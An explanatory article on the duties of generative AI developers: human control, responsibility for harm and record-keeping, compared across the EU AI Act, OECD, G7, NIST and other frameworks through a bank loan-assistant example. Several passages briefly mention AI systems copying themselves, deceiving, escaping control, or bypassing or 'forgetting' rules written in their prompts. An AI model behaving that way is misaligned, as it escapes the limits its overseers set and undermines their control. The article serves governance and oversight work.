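# What developers of generative AI products owe: human control, responsibility for harms, and records of decisions

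## What are the three duties, and who owes them?

A generative AI product is an application that produces text, images, code or actions in response to what a person asks of it. Chatbots, image generators and coding agents are the familiar kinds. Each runs on a model, a program that has learned the patterns in a large body of data and generates new material along similar lines. As these products have spread into offices, hospitals and banks, governments, international bodies and the companies themselves have drawn up rules for the people who build them. The rules differ a great deal in detail and in force, but much of what they ask comes down to three duties:

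1. Human control: a developer must build the product so that people can follow, question, stop or reverse what it does.
2. Responsibility for harm: a developer must answer for the harm its product does and help to put it right.
3. Records: a developer must write down the decisions, procedures and outcomes that somebody may later need to check.

"A developer" hides a difficulty, since several companies usually have a hand in one product.

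### One assistant, four parties

Suppose a bank's website has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about loans and can freeze a customer's account if they lose a card. The bank bought the assistant from a software firm, which built it on a language model that it pays an AI lab to access over the internet. The lab is the model developer, the software firm is the product developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user.

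BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) includes a very similar chain, with a pharmaceutical company instead of a bank and a tool that summarises meetings. (BSR is a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.) One company can also fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, builds the product and offers it to the public.

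The distinction between model and product matters in law. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. The lab's model can do many kinds of task but has no particular job until somebody gives it an interface and a purpose. The same distinction applies to agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps. The European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so a bank assistant that freezes accounts needs no legal category of its own.

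Official documents use other names for the parties, and it can be misleading that one party may fit more than one name. *Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. Both the lab and the software firm fit that description. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than private purposes, so the bank is a deployer and the customer is not. Read literally, the definition of a provider could also cover the bank if it commissioned the assistant and launched it under its own brand. Retraining the lab's model makes the software firm the provider of a new model only in some cases, according to *General-purpose AI models* by the law firm CMS. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definitions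 of provider and deployer, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

Elsewhere the labels shift again. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has a single term, "application deployer", for the software firm and the bank together. The OECD (2026), in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, groups the lab with the software firm and lists financial institutions among the users. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.)

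What each party owes depends heavily on what it is in a position to do. In the bank's case the positions look roughly like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the lab) | Training data, test results and the model's general behaviour, but little of what any one bank does with it | The model and the safeguards trained into it | Access to the model, if it runs on the lab's own servers |
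| Product developer (the software firm) | The product's design and purpose, and as much about the model as the lab discloses | The assistant's instructions, filters and interface, and sometimes the model's behaviour through further training | The product or any feature of it, if the firm still hosts it |
| Deployer (the bank) | Customers' complaints and, if it monitors them, their conversations | Where the assistant appears, what it has permission to do and which staff watch over it | The service to customers |
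| User (the customer) | One conversation | The questions | Their own use of it |

The party best placed to notice a fault often cannot fix it. The bank's staff will be the first to hear that the assistant is quoting the wrong fee. They can take it offline, but the lab has to repair the model, and it may never learn of the complaint. BSR points out that model developers have no commercial need to deal with product developers beyond the sale, and neither do product developers with deployers. A software firm that sells through resellers may have no contact with the bank at all.

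When a lab changes its model, it changes it for everyone who uses the model, so it cannot tailor the model to a particular product. BSR gives the example of the phrase "I will kill you", which has no place in a children's tutoring product but is ordinary in a thriller. Training the model never to write those words would protect children but make it worse at writing fiction. People further down the chain, who know what the product is for, therefore have to do some of the safety work.

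The power to stop is also weaker than the table may suggest. If the lab has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards. BSR concludes that the lab can then do almost nothing about that copy. The bank can always close the service, but it will usually act late because the assistant's answers go straight to the customer, whereas an employee can read a draft letter before posting it.

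### Accountability, blame and liability

Responsibility for harm is usually discussed as "accountability", a word people use for almost anything good an institution might do. Mark Bovens complained about this in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and proposed a narrower meaning that a researcher could check against the facts. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain to the forum what it did and why. The forum, which might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body, can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition also fits companies fairly well.

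Suppose the bank's assistant has told several hundred customers that they can repay a loan early without a fee, and the bank has charged them the fee anyway. If the banking regulator requires the bank to explain what happened, asks further questions, finds the explanation poor and orders refunds, that is accountability in Bovens's sense. If the lab publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards, but nobody has the standing to question the lab about it, the lab has been transparent. Bovens argues that a forum needs transparency to do its work, but that transparency alone is not accountability, because no particular body need ever scrutinise what the actor has disclosed.

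Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report its conduct and then defend it in debate. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from volunteering information because a sanction is possible, even if none is ever imposed. The sanction need not be a fine. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Bovens's view seems more useful here, since AI companies volunteer a good deal of information and the question is what happens to them if that information turns out to be poor.

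Accountability works mostly after the event, but it can also protect the bank's customers beforehand, because an actor that expects questions will often change its conduct in advance. Bovens counts this anticipation among the effects of accountability. The expectation has to be credible, since a software firm that doubts anyone will ever ask has little reason to prepare an answer.

Moral responsibility, unlike accountability, does not require a forum. An engineer at the software firm who knew that the assistant misread fee tables and kept quiet deserves blame even if no one ever finds out. People confuse the two ideas partly because of language. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility".

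Liability is a separate legal duty to compensate for harm. The bank may owe its customers money even if nobody there behaved badly, and it may pay them to settle a claim without explaining anything. The AI Verify Foundation raises the possibility of no-fault insurance for harms that other rules miss, like the schemes some American motorists already have, in which the insurer covers the loss regardless of who caused it. The customers would get their money back, but they might not learn why the assistant misled them or whether it was still doing so.

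### Why the duties need each other

Responsibility requires some control. It would be odd to hold the customer responsible for the assistant's mistakes, since the customer could not foresee or prevent them. The AI Verify Foundation therefore recommends dividing responsibility along the development chain according to how much control each party has, so that whoever can protect users does so.

A company that gives up control is still responsible for the decision to give it up. Otherwise, it could avoid responsibility just by giving up control. A lab that publishes its weights loses control of every downloaded copy, and a bank that lets the assistant change account settings with no employee watching has less control over each change. But the lab chose to publish, and the bank chose to leave the assistant unwatched. Both had full control over that choice and can explain it to a forum. A lack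 of control therefore leaves a party with little to answer for only if it never had any control to give up.

Records connect control to responsibility. The English word has its origins in bookkeeping: Bovens follows other scholars in tracing it to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it all in the Domesday Books. Modern forums need their lists too. Consider what the regulator would have to know about the loan fee. Perhaps the lab had updated the model that week and the new version read tables badly. Perhaps the software firm had altered the assistant's instructions, or the bank had uploaded last year's price list. To choose between these explanations the regulator needs the text of the conversations, the version of the model that produced them, the instructions and documents in place at the time, and the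 name of whoever approved each change. Without them each company can point to the other two, and the regulator cannot show that any of them is wrong. (How to divide the blame once the facts are in is a separate dispute.)

Missing records also weaken human control. A bank with no log can switch the assistant off, but it cannot find the customers who received the wrong answer and undo the harm. Records depend on the other duties in turn, because a complete log protects nobody if no employee, auditor or court ever opens it.

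### Four forms of duty

Each of the three duties can constrain a company a lot or hardly at all, depending on its form. Suppose somebody must keep a record of what the bank's assistant tells customers.

As an ethical principle, the demand is a statement by the lab or the bank that it values openness and traceability. This can guide staff who take it seriously, but it doesn't specify what they should record or for how long, and it gives outsiders no right to ask for the records.

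A voluntary code sets out more specific steps, and a company decides whether to adopt them. The OECD's guidance is an example. It rests on principles that governments recommend to companies, and the OECD states that this recommendation is distinct from legal liability and enforcement. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists alongside the Commission's guidelines. In Bovens's scheme, a self-imposed obligation can still create accountability, as when a company invites an auditor in. This depends on whether the auditor can ask hard questions and whether the answers have consequences.

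A statute makes accountability compulsory for the companies and products it covers, and usually names the forum that judges them. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities share supervision with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind because the people judging have detailed standards to apply.

Lastly, a court or tribunal may impose liability after harm has occurred. BSR cites Air Canada, which a tribunal found liable for damages after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. Such liability can cover conduct that no code or AI statute mentions. But it comes only after someone has suffered a loss and brought a claim, and a company in a new line of business may not know what the law required of it until a judge decides.

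The OECD observes that lawmakers increasingly turn expectations from its voluntary guidelines into legal requirements, so a step the bank's software firm may skip today could become compulsory later with little change in wording.

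## What do governance frameworks ask of developers?

Six of the main general frameworks for generative AI are voluntary, and a seventh, China's, is law. All seven touch on human control, responsibility for harm or records, but they cover the three topics very unevenly.

The oldest set of principles is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in 2024. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil. The OECD calls on "AI actors", meaning everyone actively involved in building or running a system, to follow the principles according to their roles.

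Canada and the G7 wrote codes of conduct for companies in 2023. Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), set separate measures for developers and for "managers", who operate a system and offer it to users. In the example of the bank's loan assistant, the lab and the software firm are developers and the bank is a manager. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for any organization that builds the most advanced systems, including universities and public bodies. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) describes the package that contains the G7 code as the first of its kind that the G7's leaders agreed on.

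Singapore and the United States have longer guidance. The AI Verify Foundation arranged Singapore's framework under nine headings. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a catalogue of suggested actions from the American standards agency. UNESCO's guidance of 2023 is narrower, since it concerns education and research. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* reports that UNESCO wanted governments to regulate the tools and set age limits. The guidance also lists requirements for the companies that provide them, according to Cedefop's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*. (Cedefop is the EU's agency for vocational training.)

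China's Interim Measures, also from 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is an unofficial English text. The Library of Congress (2023) explains that companies offering a service through a programming interface also count as providers, so a lab that sells access to its model this way may be one.

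| Framework | Control | Harms | Records | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Capacity for oversight; means to override, repair or retire a system | Risk management in every phase; information for people who want to challenge an output | Traceable datasets, processes and decisions | Governments and all AI actors | Political commitment |
| Canada's code (2023) | Monitoring after release | Risk assessment and safeguards | Incident database; published capabilities and limits | Developers and managers that sign | Voluntary pledge |
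| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | No separate action | Testing and mitigation before and after release | Documented decisions and incidents; transparency reports | Builders of the most advanced systems | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework (2024) | Mainly an aim for research | Agreed division of responsibility; indemnities and insurance | Standard disclosures; incident reports | Model developers, application deployers, cloud companies and policymakers | Guidance |
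| NIST profile (2024) | Plans and criteria for switching a system off | Repair procedures with timelines; reviews after incidents | Release decisions, test history, errors and near misses | Organisations that design, develop or use generative AI | Voluntary |
| UNESCO guidance (2023) | Protection of human agency in education | Data privacy and possible age limits | Depends on the rules each government adopts | Governments, educational institutions and providers | Guidance |
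| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Stopping and removing illegal output | Responsibility for output as its producer | Algorithm filing; explanations to regulators | Providers of services to the public in China | Binding |

### The power to stop a system

The OECD states the principle of human control most plainly. It says that, where appropriate, mechanisms should let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. A separate principle covers the "capacity for human agency and oversight", including when people misuse a system or use it in ways nobody intended. But the OECD does not specify who should control these mechanisms or when they should use them.

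To put the principle into practice, NIST says a company should have a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It should write down the criteria for switching a system off and review them regularly. Staff should have a procedure for referring cases that meet the criteria to whoever has authority over risk. The company should then tell users why the system is going offline and what they can use instead. NIST also suggests recording each time a human operator overrides the system.

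For the loan assistant, that would mean deciding before launch how many wrong answers about fees are too many, who will be on call at weekends, and what customers will see if the chat window is taken down. Settling this early is useful because once the product is earning money, everyone involved has a reason to delay taking it offline.

Canada's "Human Oversight and Monitoring" principle includes less oversight than its name suggests. Managers watch for harmful uses after release, and developers keep a database of reported incidents and issue updates. Neither has to show that a person can stop the system or check an answer before a customer reads it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's later *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* comes closer, recommending a policy on when to deactivate a system and a human "in the loop" to monitor and maintain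 it.

None of the G7's eleven actions is specifically about human oversight, although the G7 wants developers to test for models that copy themselves or train other models. The AI Verify Foundation treats control mostly as a research problem, saying that people's ability to align and control generative AI has to keep pace with the risks. This approach was easier to defend in 2024, when most products answered questions and few took actions. Singapore has since published a separate framework for agents, and the EU's AI Act has an article on oversight of high-risk systems.

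A harder problem arises when people try to keep control of a system and fail. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, proposed adding loss of control to NIST's list of risks, along with deception by AI systems and several others. Loss of control is not among the twelve risks in the final version. NIST explains there that it included only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. That was a reasonable rule for a practical catalogue in 2024, but it will keep any new risk out until somebody has documented it.

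### Preventing harm and paying for it

The voluntary frameworks cover preventing harm in much more detail than remedying it. The OECD holds AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their role and abilities. They should manage risks throughout a system's life and give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. Signatories to Canada's voluntary code promise to assess "reasonably foreseeable" adverse impacts, and developers must also build safeguards against them. Developers of publicly available systems should have them audited externally before release. The code has no such measure for those who manage a system's operation, so a bank can use an audited assistant for a purpose the audit didn't cover.

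NIST recommends that companies have procedures for fixing whatever triggered an incident and share a timeline for the fix with the people affected. It also recommends reviewing root causes afterwards and having a feedback system that tells users how to seek recourse. A customer who paid the wrong loan fee could learn when the assistant would be working properly again, but NIST does not say whether that customer should get the money back.

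Singapore's framework comes closest to discussing money. The AI Verify Foundation notes that Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun to cover some legal risks for their customers, such as copyright claims by third parties. It reads this as an implicit admission that developers are responsible for their training data and for how people use their models. That reading may be too generous, because an indemnity that protects a bank when a publisher sues it also helps the developer sell to banks, and it does nothing for a bank customer whom an AI assistant has misled. The Foundation does acknowledge that other kinds of harm are less well covered, and suggests updating the law and considering insurance.

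Under Article 9 of China's Interim Measures, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content, so it must answer for the output itself, however careful it was. A Canadian signatory, by contrast, has kept its promise if it assessed the risks and built proportionate safeguards, even if the system later produces something seriously harmful. Article 14 of the Chinese measures also requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

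A strict rule about content does not necessarily protect a product's users, however, because much depends on which content the state has made illegal. The Library of Congress notes that the draft of April 2023 required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The most demanding procedure therefore applies to products that might sway or organise large numbers of people. A loan assistant hardly fits that description, even if it misleads customers about fees.

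### Records for insiders and for the public

The frameworks agree most closely on records. The OECD recommends that AI actors keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that somebody can later analyse an output or respond to an inquiry. In the 2024 revision it moved this passage under accountability, where it fits better, since the purpose of traceability is to let outsiders ask questions. The G7 uses nearly the same wording, and adds records of incidents and a public report for every significant new release. The report covers the safety tests, the system's limits, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

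NIST's guidance is again the most concrete. It suggests that companies document the trade-offs and decision process behind a release even when the risk is within their tolerance, because investigators often want to understand decisions that seemed safe at the time. It also suggests that companies have a policy for retaining test histories and track near misses as well as actual errors. For incident reports, NIST proposes a minimum set of fields, including the date, the source, the impact and who was affected.

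The AI Verify Foundation compares its proposed disclosures to food labels. A developer would publish standard facts under seven headings, from the training data to the protection of users' data, and buyers could compare one model with another. It also wants developers to let outsiders report safety flaws, and then to fix and publish them within a set time. (The custom in ordinary software is 90 days.)

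To trace the wrong loan fee, the regulator needed a history of changes to that assistant, which a food label would not have provided. Canada's guide for managers comes closest to recommending such a history. In it, the ministry recommends version control, a formal process for changes, and a central store of risk assessments, incident reports and modifications. NIST's suggested inventory covers model versions and who is responsible for oversight. Public disclosures help people choose a product, but working out why it failed usually requires the company's internal records.

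### Signatures and revisions

Canada's code took effect on 27 September 2023, the day the government announced it (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023). Six more organisations signed in March 2025, including the bank CIBC and the chipmaker Intel, bringing the total to 46 (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, 2025). Other signatories include Cohere, which develops language models, as well as IBM, Mastercard and Quebec's regulator of real-estate brokers. The ministry opens the code by naming ChatGPT, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney as the systems that had captured the world's attention. The list of signatories does not include OpenAI, which made the first two, or Midjourney, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. The code therefore has a good deal of support among firms that use or adapt generative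 AI, but very little among the labs the ministry most obviously had in mind.

The G7's code has no signatories in this sense, but since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for it. A company answers a standard set of questions about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires the company itself to attest that its answers are accurate and to report at least once a year. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to join the first round, and the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or a certificate. That round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed submissions from 20 organisations for the OECD.

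The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and new material on agents. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by then, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic was not on the list. The scheme makes participating companies put their practices in writing, so that a journalist or a customer can compare them with what the companies later do. But it relies on companies' own accounts, and the worst consequence of not taking part is being left off the list.

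NIST's profile may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the parent framework, NIST (2023). As of June 2026, the agency's status page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, described that revision as under way and still listed the generative AI profile. If NIST applies the same instruction to the profile, it will have a lot to rewrite, since the twelve risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The actions on switching systems off and recording incidents could remain largely unchanged.

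The OECD has revised its principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers systems that generate content, and in May 2024 it added or expanded passages on misuse, misinformation and the ability to override a system. Although the principles are not legally binding, the G20's leaders welcomed a version of them in June 2019, and NIST adopted the OECD's definition of an AI actor.

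### How little a firm can do and still comply

Under one of the two Canadian measures on human oversight, managers should monitor a system after release for harmful uses or impacts, partly through feedback from third parties, and "inform the developer and/or implement usage controls as needed to mitigate harm". This measure is a fair test of critics' frequent complaint that the wording of these frameworks is too loose to constrain anyone.

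Suppose the bank with the loan assistant signs the code. It puts a feedback form on its website, and an employee reads the entries at the end of each month. In March she finds forty complaints that the assistant quoted the wrong fee. Her managers decide this is more an inconvenience than a harm, since anyone who complains gets a refund. Customers who never noticed the charge don't get one. The managers mention the problem to the software firm at the next quarterly meeting and leave the assistant running.

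It is hard to show that the bank has broken its promise, because it monitored the system, offered a feedback channel and informed the developer. Under the "and/or" wording it could stop there, and under "as needed" it could decide for itself whether any controls were necessary. A more conscientious bank would read a sample of conversations every week, block questions about fees after the first few complaints and call the developer the same afternoon, but both banks could truthfully say they follow the code.

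The software firm has just as much discretion over what it records. As a developer, it must keep a database of reported incidents, but if forty complaints reach it as one remark in a meeting, it may record them as a single entry or not at all.

A bank that wanted to do better could use the guide for managers from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The ministry suggests automated detection of harmful uses, response teams that know whom to alert, and a set channel for telling developers about faults. However, it describes these as steps that managers "may consider" and states that the guide is not a checklist, so a bank could skip them all.

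A loosely worded rule can still work. Negligence law rests on a phrase as loose as "reasonable care", and people know roughly what it means because courts have applied it in many cases. No court interprets the Canadian code, so each signatory decides for itself what the wording means.

### Too general, or too long

NIST's critics had nearly the opposite complaint. Murray and colleagues welcomed the draft profile but found it hard to know where to start, because NIST had marked most groups of actions as "foundational", a label that covered several hundred actions. They proposed sorting individual actions into core and non-core, and by how mature a company had to be to carry them out, since many AI developers had no internal audit function or agreed limits on risk. They also thought some of the risks were too broad to manage. For example, NIST had put people's aversion to automation under the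 same heading as a model's capacity to deceive, though the remedies have little in common.

The final profile is still long, with more than 200 actions according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each action has a number and a list of the risks it addresses, but the actions are not ranked. A long list without priorities gives a firm about as much freedom as a vague sentence does. For example, a small firm could write some terms of service, inventory its AI systems and truthfully report that it had begun to follow the profile, while putting off the awkward decision of when to switch its product off.

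Another complaint was that such documents don't make clear who should do what. *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly*, published in early 2024 by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, found risk management plans "largely silent" on the difference between developers and deployers. It argued that labs had put some safeguards into their own chatbots but required almost nothing of other companies that built on their models, and it called for NIST to set out obligations for each side. NIST has partly done so. It labels groups of actions with tasks such as development or deployment, but leaves each organisation to work out which ones apply to it. The division is clearer in Canada's code, where a firm can find its own column, and in the second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire, where it can find its own questions.

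Defenders of general wording reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The OECD wanted its standard to be "flexible enough to stand the test of time in a rapidly evolving field". Canada's ministry deliberately kept its measures general so that very different companies could use them. The OECD's record offers some support for this approach, since its five principles date from more than three years before ChatGPT and all five remain, although it had to rewrite parts of them twice within five years. Murray and colleagues also provide supporting evidence, perhaps unintentionally. One of the draft actions they identified as premature recommended tracking AI-generated content with watermarks, blockchain and similar techniques, some of which were not ready to use.

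This is a good reason not to name a technique, but a much weaker reason to leave out who must act, how soon, and what should make them stop, because none of that depends on how a model works. The AI Verify Foundation's example of a legal reporting rule is the one in the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident. An outsider can tell whether a company has missed a deadline like that. If Canada's code had given the bank two days to pass complaints on to the software firm, the rule would have suited the simple chatbots of 2019 as well as it suits the agents of 2026.

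## What must a developer build so that people stay in control?

A reporting deadline helps only if whoever receives the report can act on it. The bank employee who learns that the loan assistant is misquoting fees needs a product that lets her block the topic, find out who got a wrong answer and take the assistant offline. Whether she can do so depends largely on what the developer built. For a system that takes actions, control comes down to five abilities:

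| Ability | Usual product features | In the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits in advance | Permissions, spending caps, lists of approved tools | It can freeze an account but not close one |
| See what the system is doing | Previews, written plans, live activity views | Staff can read conversations as they happen |
| Approve or refuse an action | Approval steps, confirmation screens | An employee confirms any freeze on a business account |
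| Stop it | Pause and stop controls, withdrawal of access | One switch takes it offline and passes customers to staff |
| Undo the result | Version history, rollback, holding periods | Staff can lift a mistaken freeze |

People who work with agents every day already use most of these. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: restricting the agent before it starts, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Earlier research had concentrated on the last two. A product that offers only a review screen at the end therefore supports only one of the four.

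Limits are most dependable when the model cannot change them. A software firm can write "never close an account" into the assistant's instructions, or it can give the assistant credentials that don't allow closing accounts. The instruction is cheaper, but a model may misread it, and a persistent customer may talk the model round. IMDA (2026), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to enforce human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.)

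An agent's summary of its own work is the easiest thing for an employee to read, but it comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. If the assistant reports that it has frozen an account, the employee's screen should therefore show the account's status from the bank's records. An approval request should also give the employee enough information to decide. "Approve this action?" is nearly useless, whereas "Freeze this business account, which has 14 payments due today?" gives the employee a reason to refuse. If nobody answers the request, the product should wait.

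A stop control has to handle work in progress. By the time someone uses it, an agent may have finished half a task, queued more steps and started other agents. The developer has to decide what happens to each of these. Withdrawing the agent's access to other systems is safer than sending it a message to stop, because withdrawal doesn't depend on how the model responds.

Some actions cannot be undone. IMDA points out that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but cannot take back an email to an outsider. A developer can sometimes make an action reversible by adding a delay, such as holding each email for ten minutes before sending it. The five abilities can partly substitute for one another. Prior approval matters less if staff can lift a mistaken freeze within a minute, but an action that nobody can reverse needs a limit or an approval beforehand.

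### Article 14, element by element

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal version of these requirements, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

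Under the third paragraph, the measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. A tool that ranks job applications is high-risk under the Act, and features like these could meet each point:

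| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | A feature for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A plain account of which CVs it handles badly, and an alert when its rankings shift suddenly |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output | The recruiter reads the CV before the score appears |
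| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The factors behind each ranking, with a note on what the score does not measure |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to re-rank, restore or reconsider any applicant |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A stop button that also holds back unsent rejection letters |

The fifth paragraph concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the areas where a wrong match could do the most harm.

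For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 has no general requirement that a person approve an output before it takes effect. It also does not mention limits that a deployer sets in advance, although a provider could choose either measure under the third paragraph. The fourth paragraph applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider first decides what that means, and a regulator may later disagree. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to do it.

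### Which products it covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under the EU product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists robot-assisted surgery as an example. Or it may have a purpose listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

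That list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, but not answering questions about loans or freezing an account. The bank's assistant therefore falls outside Article 14 until somebody asks it to judge who should get a loan. Many chatbots also fall outside it, because drafting emails, suggesting recipes and playing a fictional character are not on the list.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product sorting CVs. However, EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* notes that the draft leaves general-purpose systems out of the election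 category if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing the vote. Under a strict reading of the draft, many general assistants whose developers have so far assumed they were exempt could count as high-risk. But the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, so adding an approval step does not avoid that classification. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid it either. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives the example of agents that feed data to a decision-making system, and the draft treats them all as a single system. If the bank itself changed its loan assistant to assess creditworthiness, the bank could take on the provider's obligations.

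As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The EU's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one standard by October 2026, on quality management. (Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026.)

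Under the amended Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years if its developer makes no significant design changes. Generative products change often, so their exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

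### When control is meaningful

A product can have all five abilities and still leave nobody in charge. For example, it is doubtful that an employee who approves 300 account freezes a day controls those decisions, even though she has a button to press. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to identify what is missing in such cases. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people often used it without an agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

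A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The reason for freezing an account is to protect the customer from theft. An assistant that tracks this reason will freeze the account when a card goes missing, but not if the customer finds the card a moment later. An assistant that freezes the account whenever the word "lost" appears does not track the reason, even if it usually gets the right result.

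The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects. For example, the assistant might sometimes freeze a couple's joint account when only one of them has lost a card. If the bank's managers never learned this, and the software firm's engineers assumed the managers knew, the freeze may not trace to anyone in the required sense, even though dozens of people worked on the product.

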